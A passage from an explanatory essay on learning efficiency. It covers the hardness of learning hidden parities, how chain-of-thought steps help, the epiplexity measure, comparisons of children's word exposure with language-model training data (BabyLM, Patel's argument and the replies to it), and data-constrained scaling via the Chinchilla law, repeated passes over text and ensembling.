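The difficulty is proven for one large class of learners, those in the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, a learner names a property, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is 1", and receives the fraction of examples that have it, to within some tolerance τ. It never sees an individual example. A learner with real data can estimate each fraction by averaging over about 1/τ² examples. Kearns designed the model for learning from noisy data, and averages suit that purpose because random errors in the labels weaken a pattern without destroying it.

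The proof that such learners fail on parities relies on the lack of partial credit, meaning that any two different parity rules are uncorrelated. The rules therefore behave like perpendicular directions, and the squares of a query's correlations with them add up to at most 1. This means at most 1/τ² parities can shift the answer by more than the tolerance τ. For all the others, the learner may get the same reply it would have got from coin-flip labels, so each query eliminates at most about 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.001, which takes about a million examples per query, each query rules out up to a million candidates, and the problem with 2.6 × 10²³ candidates still needs some 10¹⁷ queries.

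This bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but it applies only to learners that work with averages. It doesn't apply to elimination, which uses each example as an exact equation. Blum and colleagues show that their algorithm can learn the rule quickly even from noisy labels if the subset lies within a short enough stretch at the start of the row, while learners limited to statistical queries provably can't.

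### What gradient descent does

Neural networks mostly learn from averages. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the average error on a batch of examples, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Gradient descent can get around the statistical-query bound if the averages are extremely precise and the network is specially designed, but ordinary training doesn't have that precision.

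Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the bound. They trained fifteen kinds of small network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least a fifth of the 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates they tried. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is near the best possible with statistical queries, though the growth became steeper for larger n. Networks also learned a parity of three bits out of 50 when 49% of the labels were wrong. At that noise level, each label provides about 0.0003 bits of information, so even an ideal learner would need some 50,000 labels. Elimination fails with so much noise, so the networks are very unlikely to have discovered it.

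In most of these runs the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if the network were searching at random. The parameters attached to the relevant bits were growing all along. The average adjustment for a relevant bit differs very slightly from that for an irrelevant bit, and the difference accumulates over many batches. By the paper's analysis, detecting this difference takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For a subset of four out of about 50 bits, that is about 125,000, compared with an information limit of about 18.

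Some of that excess comes from using new examples at every step. When Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on a fixed set of far fewer than n^k examples, some networks memorised the set and, much later, found the rule that also worked on new rows (an effect known as grokking). If the set was too small, the networks never found the rule. Extra passes can therefore replace some of the data, but the number of examples needed stays well above the information limit.

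### Showing the steps

Suppose a teacher also writes down the running total: the value of bit 3, then whether bits 3 and 17 add up to an odd number, then whether all three bits do. The learner can now look for one bit at a time, with 50 candidates for the first, 49 for the second and 48 for the third, or 147 in total instead of 19,600. For ten bits out of 1,000, the total is about 10,000 instead of 2.6 × 10²³. The extra labels provide at most ten times as much information per example, so nearly all of the saving is in computation.

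Language models can produce such steps as text before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports experiments on parity with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Models that learned to write out the steps got every answer right on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. Models trained only on the final answers got 66% right at 8 bits and did no better than chance on longer inputs. Another group was trained to predict the running totals but answered without writing anything down, and 15 of 18 runs succeeded. So these networks can represent the rule, but they need the steps during training to find it.

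*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves something similar for a simplified one-layer transformer. The model first learns a hidden parity from worked steps, and training then removes the steps a few at a time until the model gives the answer directly. Steps also help with noisy parities. Researchers believe these are intractable to learn from final answers alone, but according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, they become tractable when the learner sees the intermediate values, even if those are noisy too.

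Somebody still has to provide the steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) examines a model that must produce a long chain of parities and gets a reward only if the whole chain is right. The model's chance of succeeding by trial and error is exponentially small in the length of the chain, so reinforcement learning almost never gets a reward to learn from. Revealing part of the solution turns a three-bit parity into an easier two-bit one. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model develops its own internal codes for the intermediate steps. But the training schedule starts with the parity of one bit, then moves to two, then three, so its designers had already broken the problem into steps.

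### Epiplexity

Shannon's entropy makes no distinction between a pattern that a learner could find and one that is out of its reach. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does, which they call epiplexity. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and also generate such data, within a time limit T. Of these they choose the one that minimises

length of P in bits + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

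The first term is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can use. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. The best program for coin flips is very short and treats all outcomes as equally likely, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is large. Both are small for an endlessly repeating pattern.

A million binary digits produced by a pseudorandom generator from a 256-bit seed have a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, the digits have almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer with realistic computing power. Noisy parity labels should look much the same to an observer that can't find the parity rule.

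The definition limits the time for running the program but not the time for finding it. A fixed parity rule such as "add up bits 3, 17 and 41" is a short, fast program, so it counts as structure even for a learner that would never discover it. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could restrict the list of programs to those a given training method can reach. Their practical estimates come close to that because they are based on training actual networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the curve of the network's prediction error during training and the curve's final level. A network that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed a lot of structure.

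In one of their experiments, they took a rule that is easy to apply to a 32-bit input but hard to reverse, hid some of the input bits, and trained a language model to predict the output from the rest. With h bits hidden, even a perfect predictor would have h bits of uncertainty about the output. The models reached that limit, but the computation required grew exponentially with h, as if they were testing all 2^h possible values of the hidden bits.

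They also compared real datasets at the same computing budget. Ordinary web text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small images, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail in individual pixels. The number of bits in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much a learner can get out of it, which was also titotal's complaint about the falling apple. However, high time-bounded entropy could come from either true noise or a pattern that takes more computation to find.

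### How firm the barriers are

Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard for every algorithm. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Cryptographers rely on the hardness of problems like noisy parity because years of attempts to find fast algorithms have failed. The results on pseudorandom generators above also depend on an unproven assumption, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

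Even the methods for guessing which problems are hard have proved unreliable. One popular method considers only tests that combine a few pieces of the data at a time (low-degree polynomials). In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that for a broad class of problems, if all such tests fail, every fast algorithm fails too. Elimination solves noise-free parity equations that these tests can't distinguish from coin flips, so the conjecture included conditions meant to exclude such cases. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted one version of the conjecture, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted another. For the sparse equations that Bangachev studies, the method also predicts that some cases are hard even though known algorithms solve them.

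AI systems have begun to find better algorithms. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method for multiplying integers that is slightly faster than a limit few people expected to be beaten, though thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, relays the judgment that it isn't practical. In December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards.

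### Parities and natural data

Theorists chose parities because they are so uninformative, but the difficulty depends on the bits being independent and evenly split between 0 and 1. If each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time, then under the three-bit rule the label is 1 in 62.5% of the examples where bit 17 is 1 and in 37.5% of those where it is 0. For an irrelevant bit, the two percentages are the same. A learner can therefore check the bits one by one, and averages over a few hundred examples will usually pick out all three relevant bits.

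Natural data have a lot of this unevenness, so a learner can often get part of a rule right and be rewarded for it. Some files contain strings that look patternless, such as passwords and cryptographic keys, but a model loses little by failing to predict them. It would matter more if ordinary tasks involved parity-like searches. Barak and colleagues raise this possibility for language processing and writing programs but don't settle it. A detective story may be a mild case. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader, or a model predicting the next word, has to work backwards from the clues to the name.

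People have no obvious advantage on the pure version of the problem. Someone working by hand with twenty rows of 50 bits, testing one candidate subset every ten seconds, would take 54 hours to test all 19,600. A person who knows elimination can do better with more rows, and so can a language model that can write and run a program for it, regardless of what its own training could have discovered. Hidden parities therefore give no reason to expect a machine to need more examples than a person does, and the large gap in how many examples they need to learn language must have some other cause.

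## A child's hundred million words and a language model's trillions of tokens

The best-known argument that machines learn inefficiently compares word counts. Children have nearly adult grammar by age 12, after hearing at most about 100 million words, while developers train language models on tens of trillions of tokens. Neither figure can be compared with an agreed information limit, because calculating one would require a stated prior over all the languages a child might be born into. Children show that 100 million words are enough for a learner with a human brain and the rest of a human childhood, so that figure is an upper bound on the minimum such a learner needs, which may be much lower.

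### Counting the words

Researchers often count the words around a child with LENA, a small recorder worn in a vest pocket. Its software estimates how many words adults speak within about ten feet, whether or not they are talking to the child, according to *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*. In a reliability test, the software's labels for adult words matched those of human transcribers 82% of the time. The count leaves out television and other devices, according to *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China*.

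*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings by Gilkerson and colleagues and older observations by Hart and Risley to estimate that children hear 3 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years that comes to 36 to 84 million, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. Gilkerson's recordings stop at age four, so the figure for older children is an extrapolation, and it excludes what they read. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, and gets 200 million by adulthood.

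Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong post that replies to arguments like Patel's, lists newer open models trained on 36 and 40 trillion. Patel estimates that the leading models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions.

Dividing 15 trillion by 100 million gives 150,000, and dividing 40 trillion by 36 million gives about 1.1 million. Tokens are shorter than words, so counting words on both sides would reduce these ratios by perhaps a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller ratio of three or four orders of magnitude, which fits earlier models. The LessWrong post also gives roughly four, although its own counts imply more than five. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, treats every such comparison as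 accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, which seems right.

The ratio compares how much language each learner took in, but sample efficiency also depends on the skill reached, and children and language models end up with different skills. Llama 3's data covered dozens of languages, and 17% of it was computer code. Even the models of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next word of a text, which is what pretraining trains them to do. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the text a model needed, since developers had plenty of it and little reason to use less. Finding that out requires training models on as many words as a child takes in and testing what they learn.

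### The BabyLM challenge

A group of language researchers has run a yearly contest called BabyLM since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers supply text that includes speech to children, other conversation, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia articles, but entrants can use their own.

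In the contest's first year, models could go through their text any number of times, and the winner made hundreds of passes. Wilcox and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came in the first 20. The rules now allow about ten passes, because the organisers consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. The rules don't limit computation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 contest, notes that by some estimates the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does.

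The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The best models of 2023 scored only a few percentage points below people. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 some entries were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

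A network trained only on text can come fairly close to human judgments of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Training does go over the text ten times, which makes a billion words of exposure, and choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than holding a conversation. But on this test, the remaining gap is closer to a factor of ten than to the full ratio of 150,000.

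The same models do far worse on other tests. They score barely above the 50% expected from guessing on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge. They are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. The organisers had to keep retraining the models for some of the test tasks, because training on 100 million words was not enough for them to learn reliably from examples in a prompt.

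Progress within the word limit has been uneven. In the 2025 Strict track, the best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of a baseline built on the previous year's winning method. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the best baseline by only one point, 58.3 to 57.3. Attempts to make the models' experience more like a child's have had little success. No model that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines, and none trained by interacting with a larger "teacher" model beat the best text-only entries. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) also cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve models' grammar.

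The 2026 contest added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. As of 6 May, the best grammar score posted in any of the three languages was 80.75%, a Strict result on the English test, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe an entry that led the multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They had a large language model summarise the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. The large model had itself learned from far more than 100 million words, and some of what it learned presumably reached the small model through the rewritten text.

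### Patel's case and the reply

Patel argues that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. In Patel's view, models have improved over the past few years mainly because companies gave them more and better data, and there is little sign that they have become better at learning from it. Part of Patel's evidence is that free models catch up with the leading commercial ones quickly, in about four months by one estimate. A rival can collect data by querying a public model but can't copy its training methods that way, so catching up should take longer if methods were the main source of progress.

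*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* answers that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A person who learns something new has years of seeing, moving and talking to build on, while a network starts from random numbers. Some real inefficiency remains, but the post expects developers to reduce it by familiar means, most of which save data by spending more computation. (The two also disagree about how much data a larger model would save. Patel's calculation allows a factor of about ten at most.)

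### Whether the senses count

A child hears words while looking at, touching and moving among the things they describe. When someone points at a striped, horse-like animal and says "zebra", the child already has a concept of animals and only has to attach a label. A model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra".

In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared the visual data a child receives with the text used to train a language model. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. If each carries 10 bytes per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 1,150 terabytes of visual data. Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each are only 20 terabytes, so the child has received 57 times as much data, and by the age of 12 about 170 times as much.

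The LessWrong post supports LeCun's general argument but concludes that his estimate is too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinal cells responding to natural scenes, and used the results to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre per second, whereas LeCun used 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The two eyes also see nearly the same thing, so the post counts the second eye as adding only a fifth as much information as the first. Training sets have also grown since LeCun made his estimate.

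| | LeCun's figures, extended to age 12 | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per optic nerve fibre | 80 bits a second | about 10 bits a second |
| Both eyes together | 2 eyes' worth | 1.2 eyes' worth |
| Visual data by age 12 | about 3,450 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |
| Training text | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Visual data divided by text | about 170 | about 4 |

The 80 terabytes measure storage space. If we instead count information, at about four bits per token, the ratio rises to 15, and the post's guess is that hearing, touch and the other senses might double it. By this count a 12-year-old has received more data than a leading model, the reverse of the original comparison.

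Patel also estimates the total with the senses included, and gets only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, or between 25 and a few hundred per waking second. The post's visual rate is about 3 million tokens per second, at four bits per token. It is so much higher because it counts nearly everything the retina transmits, while Patel's estimate seems to count something closer to a compact description of the scene. A count of retinal bits probably overstates what a child could learn from by a very large factor, though nobody has a good estimate of that factor. The post acknowledges that its figure ignores repetition over longer periods, and a child who spends an hour in the same room receives a great deal of it. Much of the rest may be unpredictable detail, which made up almost all of the small images that Finzi and colleagues measured.

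People who lack a sense provide more direct evidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in a comment on the post that vision supplies perhaps 99% of the data that reach the brain, yet people blind from birth are as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight. Byrnes makes the same point about deafblind people. Byrnes says anyone who includes vision in the human total should also put blind people on the chart and include training images in the models' total. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who only sign and read take in far less than 200 million words. That claim is doubtful, because Patel doesn't count signed words, and a household of fluent signers may produce about as many words as a household of speakers.

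The evidence from blindness counts strongly against the view that people learn quickly because they take in so much visual data. Other senses may still matter. A blind child can handle a cup, drop it, and hear someone complain, and may learn as much from a little of this experience as from a lot of text. The BabyLM results can't settle whether sensory experience helps, because the image data consisted of pictures with captions, and the organisers suspect that the form in which they supplied the pictures held the models back.

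### What fits in a genome

Another reply to Patel is that evolution pretrained people over hundreds of millions of years. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, or 2 bits, which comes to about 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel mistakenly writes 3 gigabytes, which understates the case.) Only 1 or 2% of the genome codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within a lifetime.

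The LessWrong post largely agrees. It argues that citing evolution as the explanation leaves open what those base pairs encode. They may encode the brain's basic wiring, its learning procedure, and inborn rewards such as curiosity, hunger and the wish for company. A reward such as curiosity might be simple enough for engineers to rediscover. More specialised rewards took a long time to evolve, and developers would have to use computation to find substitutes.

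The size of the genome limits how many facts evolution could encode in it, but not how much data those facts can save a learner. In the hidden parity problem with 1,000 bits, a learner that doesn't know the size of the subset needs about 1,000 clean examples. Telling it that exactly ten bits matter takes about ten bits of information and lowers the minimum to about 78 examples. A little inherited information about how languages work could likewise greatly reduce how much language a child needs to hear.

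Although the genome is small compared with a large model, it can hold more than ten times the information in 100 million words of English, which comes to some 530 million bits at the post's rough rate of one bit per character. Most of the genome concerns things other than language, and nobody knows how much of it shapes how children learn to talk. But it has room for a prior that matters, and an experiment by two cognitive scientists gives some idea of what a compact prior can do.

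### A network with a head start

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a program that uses Bayes' rule to learn artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB", which allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program's prior favours rules built from few basic operations, and the program can often work out the rule from ten strings or fewer. It comes fairly close to an ideal learner for such languages, but it can take up to a week to learn one and can't handle a large body of English.

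McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a neural network a similar prior in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, later published in *Nature Communications* (2025). They sampled thousands of artificial languages from such a prior, so simple languages came up most often. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting parameters so that a new copy would make fewer mistakes after the same training. After many rounds, the network could learn a new language of this kind quickly from its starting parameters.

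McCoy and Griffiths tested the prepared network on 56 languages that had played no part in its preparation. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to reach the same score. The prepared network, with the same design and the same training on each language as the ordinary one, needed about as many as the Bayesian program, and it never took longer than two and a half minutes. They also trained it on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. It did better than an ordinary network at handling phrases nested inside phrases and at picking up speakers' tendency to reuse a sentence pattern they have just heard.

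*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) disputed both the result and its description. The score in the first experiment considers only the 25 most frequent strings of a language, many of which the network sees in training. In one of the languages, every string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After 1,000 examples the prepared network had a perfect score, but it placed the end of the string correctly only for strings with up to 38 A's. Training on 100,000 examples raised this limit to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself and would be right at any length.

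Well and colleagues also found that the network got worse at predicting new strings if they trained it for more than the 6 to 15 passes that McCoy and Griffiths used, which wouldn't happen with a true Bayesian learner. They conclude that the method provides a good starting point but not a real prior. A good starting point is also a prior in the broad sense, so the dispute about the word matters less than the network's failures. The preparation made the network about ten times faster at learning the common strings, but the network still didn't learn the general rule.

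A tenfold saving on toy languages is also far short of 150,000-fold. A more recent experiment used ordinary language modelling. According to the LessWrong post, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on about 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns, each generated by a different simple rule, and then on text. The patterns contained no language, but the network learned from text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster after training on them. It also did better than a network prepared on ten times as much ordinary web text. Practice at finding hidden rules evidently helps with language, though so far by a modest factor.

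### The next skill

Patel also argues that even if trillions of tokens of pretraining only make up for a model's lack of evolution and childhood, a pretrained model should then need no more training to learn its next skill than an educated adult does. Patel observes that companies still spend billions of dollars a year on expert demonstrations, and that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. For instance, companies advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files. Someone who can already program can learn another programming language without nearly that many teachers. In reinforcement learning, a model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice.

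The LessWrong post points to in-context learning. A leading model can often pick up an invented notation from a single example, use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, and follow the conventions of a company's code within a session. A person learns these things about as fast, so slow learning isn't built into neural networks. The post compares this to the child and the zebra, where most of the learning needed had happened earlier.

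Both observations are accurate, and they concern different demands. Companies buy expert data to make a model dependable across thousands of variations of a job, and to make the skill permanent. A model loses what it learns in context when the session ends, unless someone saves the material and supplies it again. The expense is also easier to justify for a model than for a person because, as Patel says, a company can spread it over billions of sessions.

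It is less clear how far in-context learning can take a model beyond what it already knows. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tested this by filtering web text down to 88 billion tokens of American elementary-school material, up to grade 5. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on the filtered text and a second model of the same kind on unfiltered text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, the model trained on filtered text described it as a cat with two faces.

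Three worked examples for each type of mathematics problem improved the filtered model's results slightly on elementary-school problems and not at all on harder ones. Written explanations made no difference. Further training with rewards helped mostly on elementary-school problems, even when the practice problems came from higher grades. With 1,024 attempts at each grade 8 problem, the filtered model solved fewer than half as many problems as the unfiltered one.

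This counts against the idea that a few examples can replace missing background. It is weaker evidence about how people and machines compare, because a ten-year-old wouldn't learn algebra from three worked examples either, and schools allow several years for it. Li and colleagues also caution that in-context learning may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest ones. Their test resembles giving a fifth-grader an eighth-grade exam, whereas Patel's educated programmer already has nearly all the relevant background.

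Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the parts of a network that support in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In words, that is roughly 20 to 40 times the 100 million a child hears in childhood. A leading model's training text is thousands of times larger than those 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can guess the meaning of a new word from one or two uses long before they have heard 100 million words.

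## Training a language model on a fixed amount of text

Children learn from far less language than today's models do, so it is natural to ask how much more a network could get out of the same text. The usual starting point is a formula from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The results fitted a formula now called the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it:

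L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters on the right are constants that researchers estimate from the results.

The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. Both shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow, while E stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no learner could remove. For example, the next word after "She ordered a cup of" might be "tea" or "coffee", and a learner couldn't be certain which, however much text it had read.

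The original constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants implied that the best use of a computing budget was about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's two other methods pointed to about 20, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla itself. The corrected fit also gives about 20:

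L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.82, 0.081 and 0.075. By this estimate, more than 90% of the model's loss comes from unpredictability in the text, and less than 4% comes from the limited amount of training text.

### How much text an unlimited model would save

Some people expect larger models to learn from much less data. The brain has some 100 trillion synapses, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so models seem to have room to grow. The Chinchilla law gives an estimate of how much data that growth would save.

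Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large gets half as much text. The loss is lowest where a slightly larger model would remove exactly as much error as the lost text would add. In symbols, that is where

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point the size term is β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now suppose that parameters cost nothing. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be larger by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of text needed falls by a factor of

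(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 9 with the original constants and about 7 with the corrected ones. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to results from a different collection of web text and got 0.353 for both exponents, which also gives 7. Patel's limit of about ten comes from the original constants, and because of that limit Patel thinks size alone can't explain the human advantage.

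The derivation assumes a model that started at the best balance of size and text. Developers often train smaller models on much more text than this balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and most of its removable error comes from its size. The corrected law implies that an infinitely large model could match it with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, less than 1/160 as many. Patel's limit therefore applies to models near the best balance, but not to every model in use.

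### Why this is only one recipe

The constants apply to a particular kind of network, trained by gradient descent on a single pass through its text. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their data exponent of 0.28 is far below the 0.5 that theory allows for this style of training, and they encourage others to raise it. So the law gives only an upper bound on how much text a learner needs.

Even for that learner, researchers disagree about the formula. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that parameters and text help more together than the Chinchilla law predicts. They raise the sum of the two error terms to a further power, which they estimate at 0.3 to 0.45 in their main experiments. This reduced the average error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set of results, but barely reduced it on another. The extra power cancels out of the data-saving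 calculation, so the same expression applies. It gives savings of about 3-fold to 14-fold across their fits to the two full sets of results, with and without the extra power.

The new formula also lowers E, from 1.75 to 1.14 on one set and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the other. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of their models was large enough for the loss to level off. The results are consistent with either a permanent floor or an error that is still slowly declining, so a fitted E is a poor measurement of the entropy of text. E could also include patterns that exist in the text but take too much computation to find, like the hidden parities.

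In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other constants that match published results at least as well as the standard fit. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget in each of four sets of results. The alternatives' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, but in an artificial example two nearly perfect fits still differed by a factor of 75. The practical advice on balancing model size and amount of text has proved more reliable, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it under various changes to the method.

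### Reading the same text many times

The simplest way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to train on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which training on the same text for up to four passes was nearly as useful as training on new text. Further passes help less, and eventually the model overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

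In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. They first tried the standard recipe, choosing the best model size and number of passes over the text. The loss went no lower than 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They first increased weight decay, a setting that pulls all the parameters slightly towards zero during training, which reduces memorisation. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger models again performed better than smaller ones, and extrapolating the trend gave an estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

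They then trained a group of models, called an ensemble, separately on the same text, each with different random starting values, and combined their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that text contains many overlapping clues to the next word, and each model learns to rely on different ones.

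Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 with infinitely many infinitely large models. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. People usually quote this figure, but it is an extrapolation. To match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters, the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text. To match their best single model, it would need 2.09 times as much.

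An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. One way to avoid this is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. A single small model trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

### The Slowrun contest

In February 2026 the research company Q Labs started a public contest in which entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and compete for the lowest loss on text that the models haven't seen. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, and 18 billion in total, did as well as an ordinary model would with a billion tokens, which is ten times as much text.

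The saving takes a lot of computation. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026) described a tenfold saving from eight models, each trained on 32 passes through the text. Together they processed 25.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, to save 900 million. The money involved is still small. The contest's starting entry cost about $12 to train, and a leading entry from early March ran for 16 hours, which would be about $250 at the same hourly rate. Q Labs allowed entries in the unlimited category to use up to 64 high-end chips for a week, or about 100,000 times the computation of one quick pass through the text.

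Mandal and colleagues found a way to produce many different models with less computation. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters. When the rate is low, the parameters settle, and they save a copy of the model. Raising the rate again pushes the model towards a different solution. After a few rounds, they also train each new copy to match the previous copy's probabilities. Finally, they use separate text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

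They cite Solomonoff induction as an inspiration, but the resemblance is loose. Their copies are all networks of the same design, weighted by how well they predict together instead of by simplicity.

The method matched the eight-model ensemble with 56 passes through the text instead of 256. With 960 passes it reached a loss of 2.987, equivalent to training on 12.9 times as much text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physics also rose modestly, from 64.4% for the eight-model ensemble to 66.0%.

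By October, researchers had turned to the question of how best to divide a computing budget. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) showed that an earlier recipe for training on 100 million tokens gives worse results once the budget passes about 10^19 operations, because it uses the same weight decay for every model size and number of passes. They adjusted these settings as the budget grew, and beyond a certain point they spent nearly all the extra computation on more models instead of larger ones. With these changes, the loss kept falling up to 10^20 operations, the largest budget they tried.

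### Whether the savings last at full scale

These experiments use far less text than commercial models are trained on. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion tokens, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) used up to 3 billion, one five-thousandth of the amount used to train Llama 3.

If two recipes have the same E and data exponent and differ only in the constant B, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's data at every scale. Kim and colleagues' recipes had exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and values of E between 1.89 and 1.96, close enough to suggest that a fivefold saving would persist. But they fitted only four dataset sizes, and a small difference in exponent matters a lot when extrapolating by a factor of thousands.

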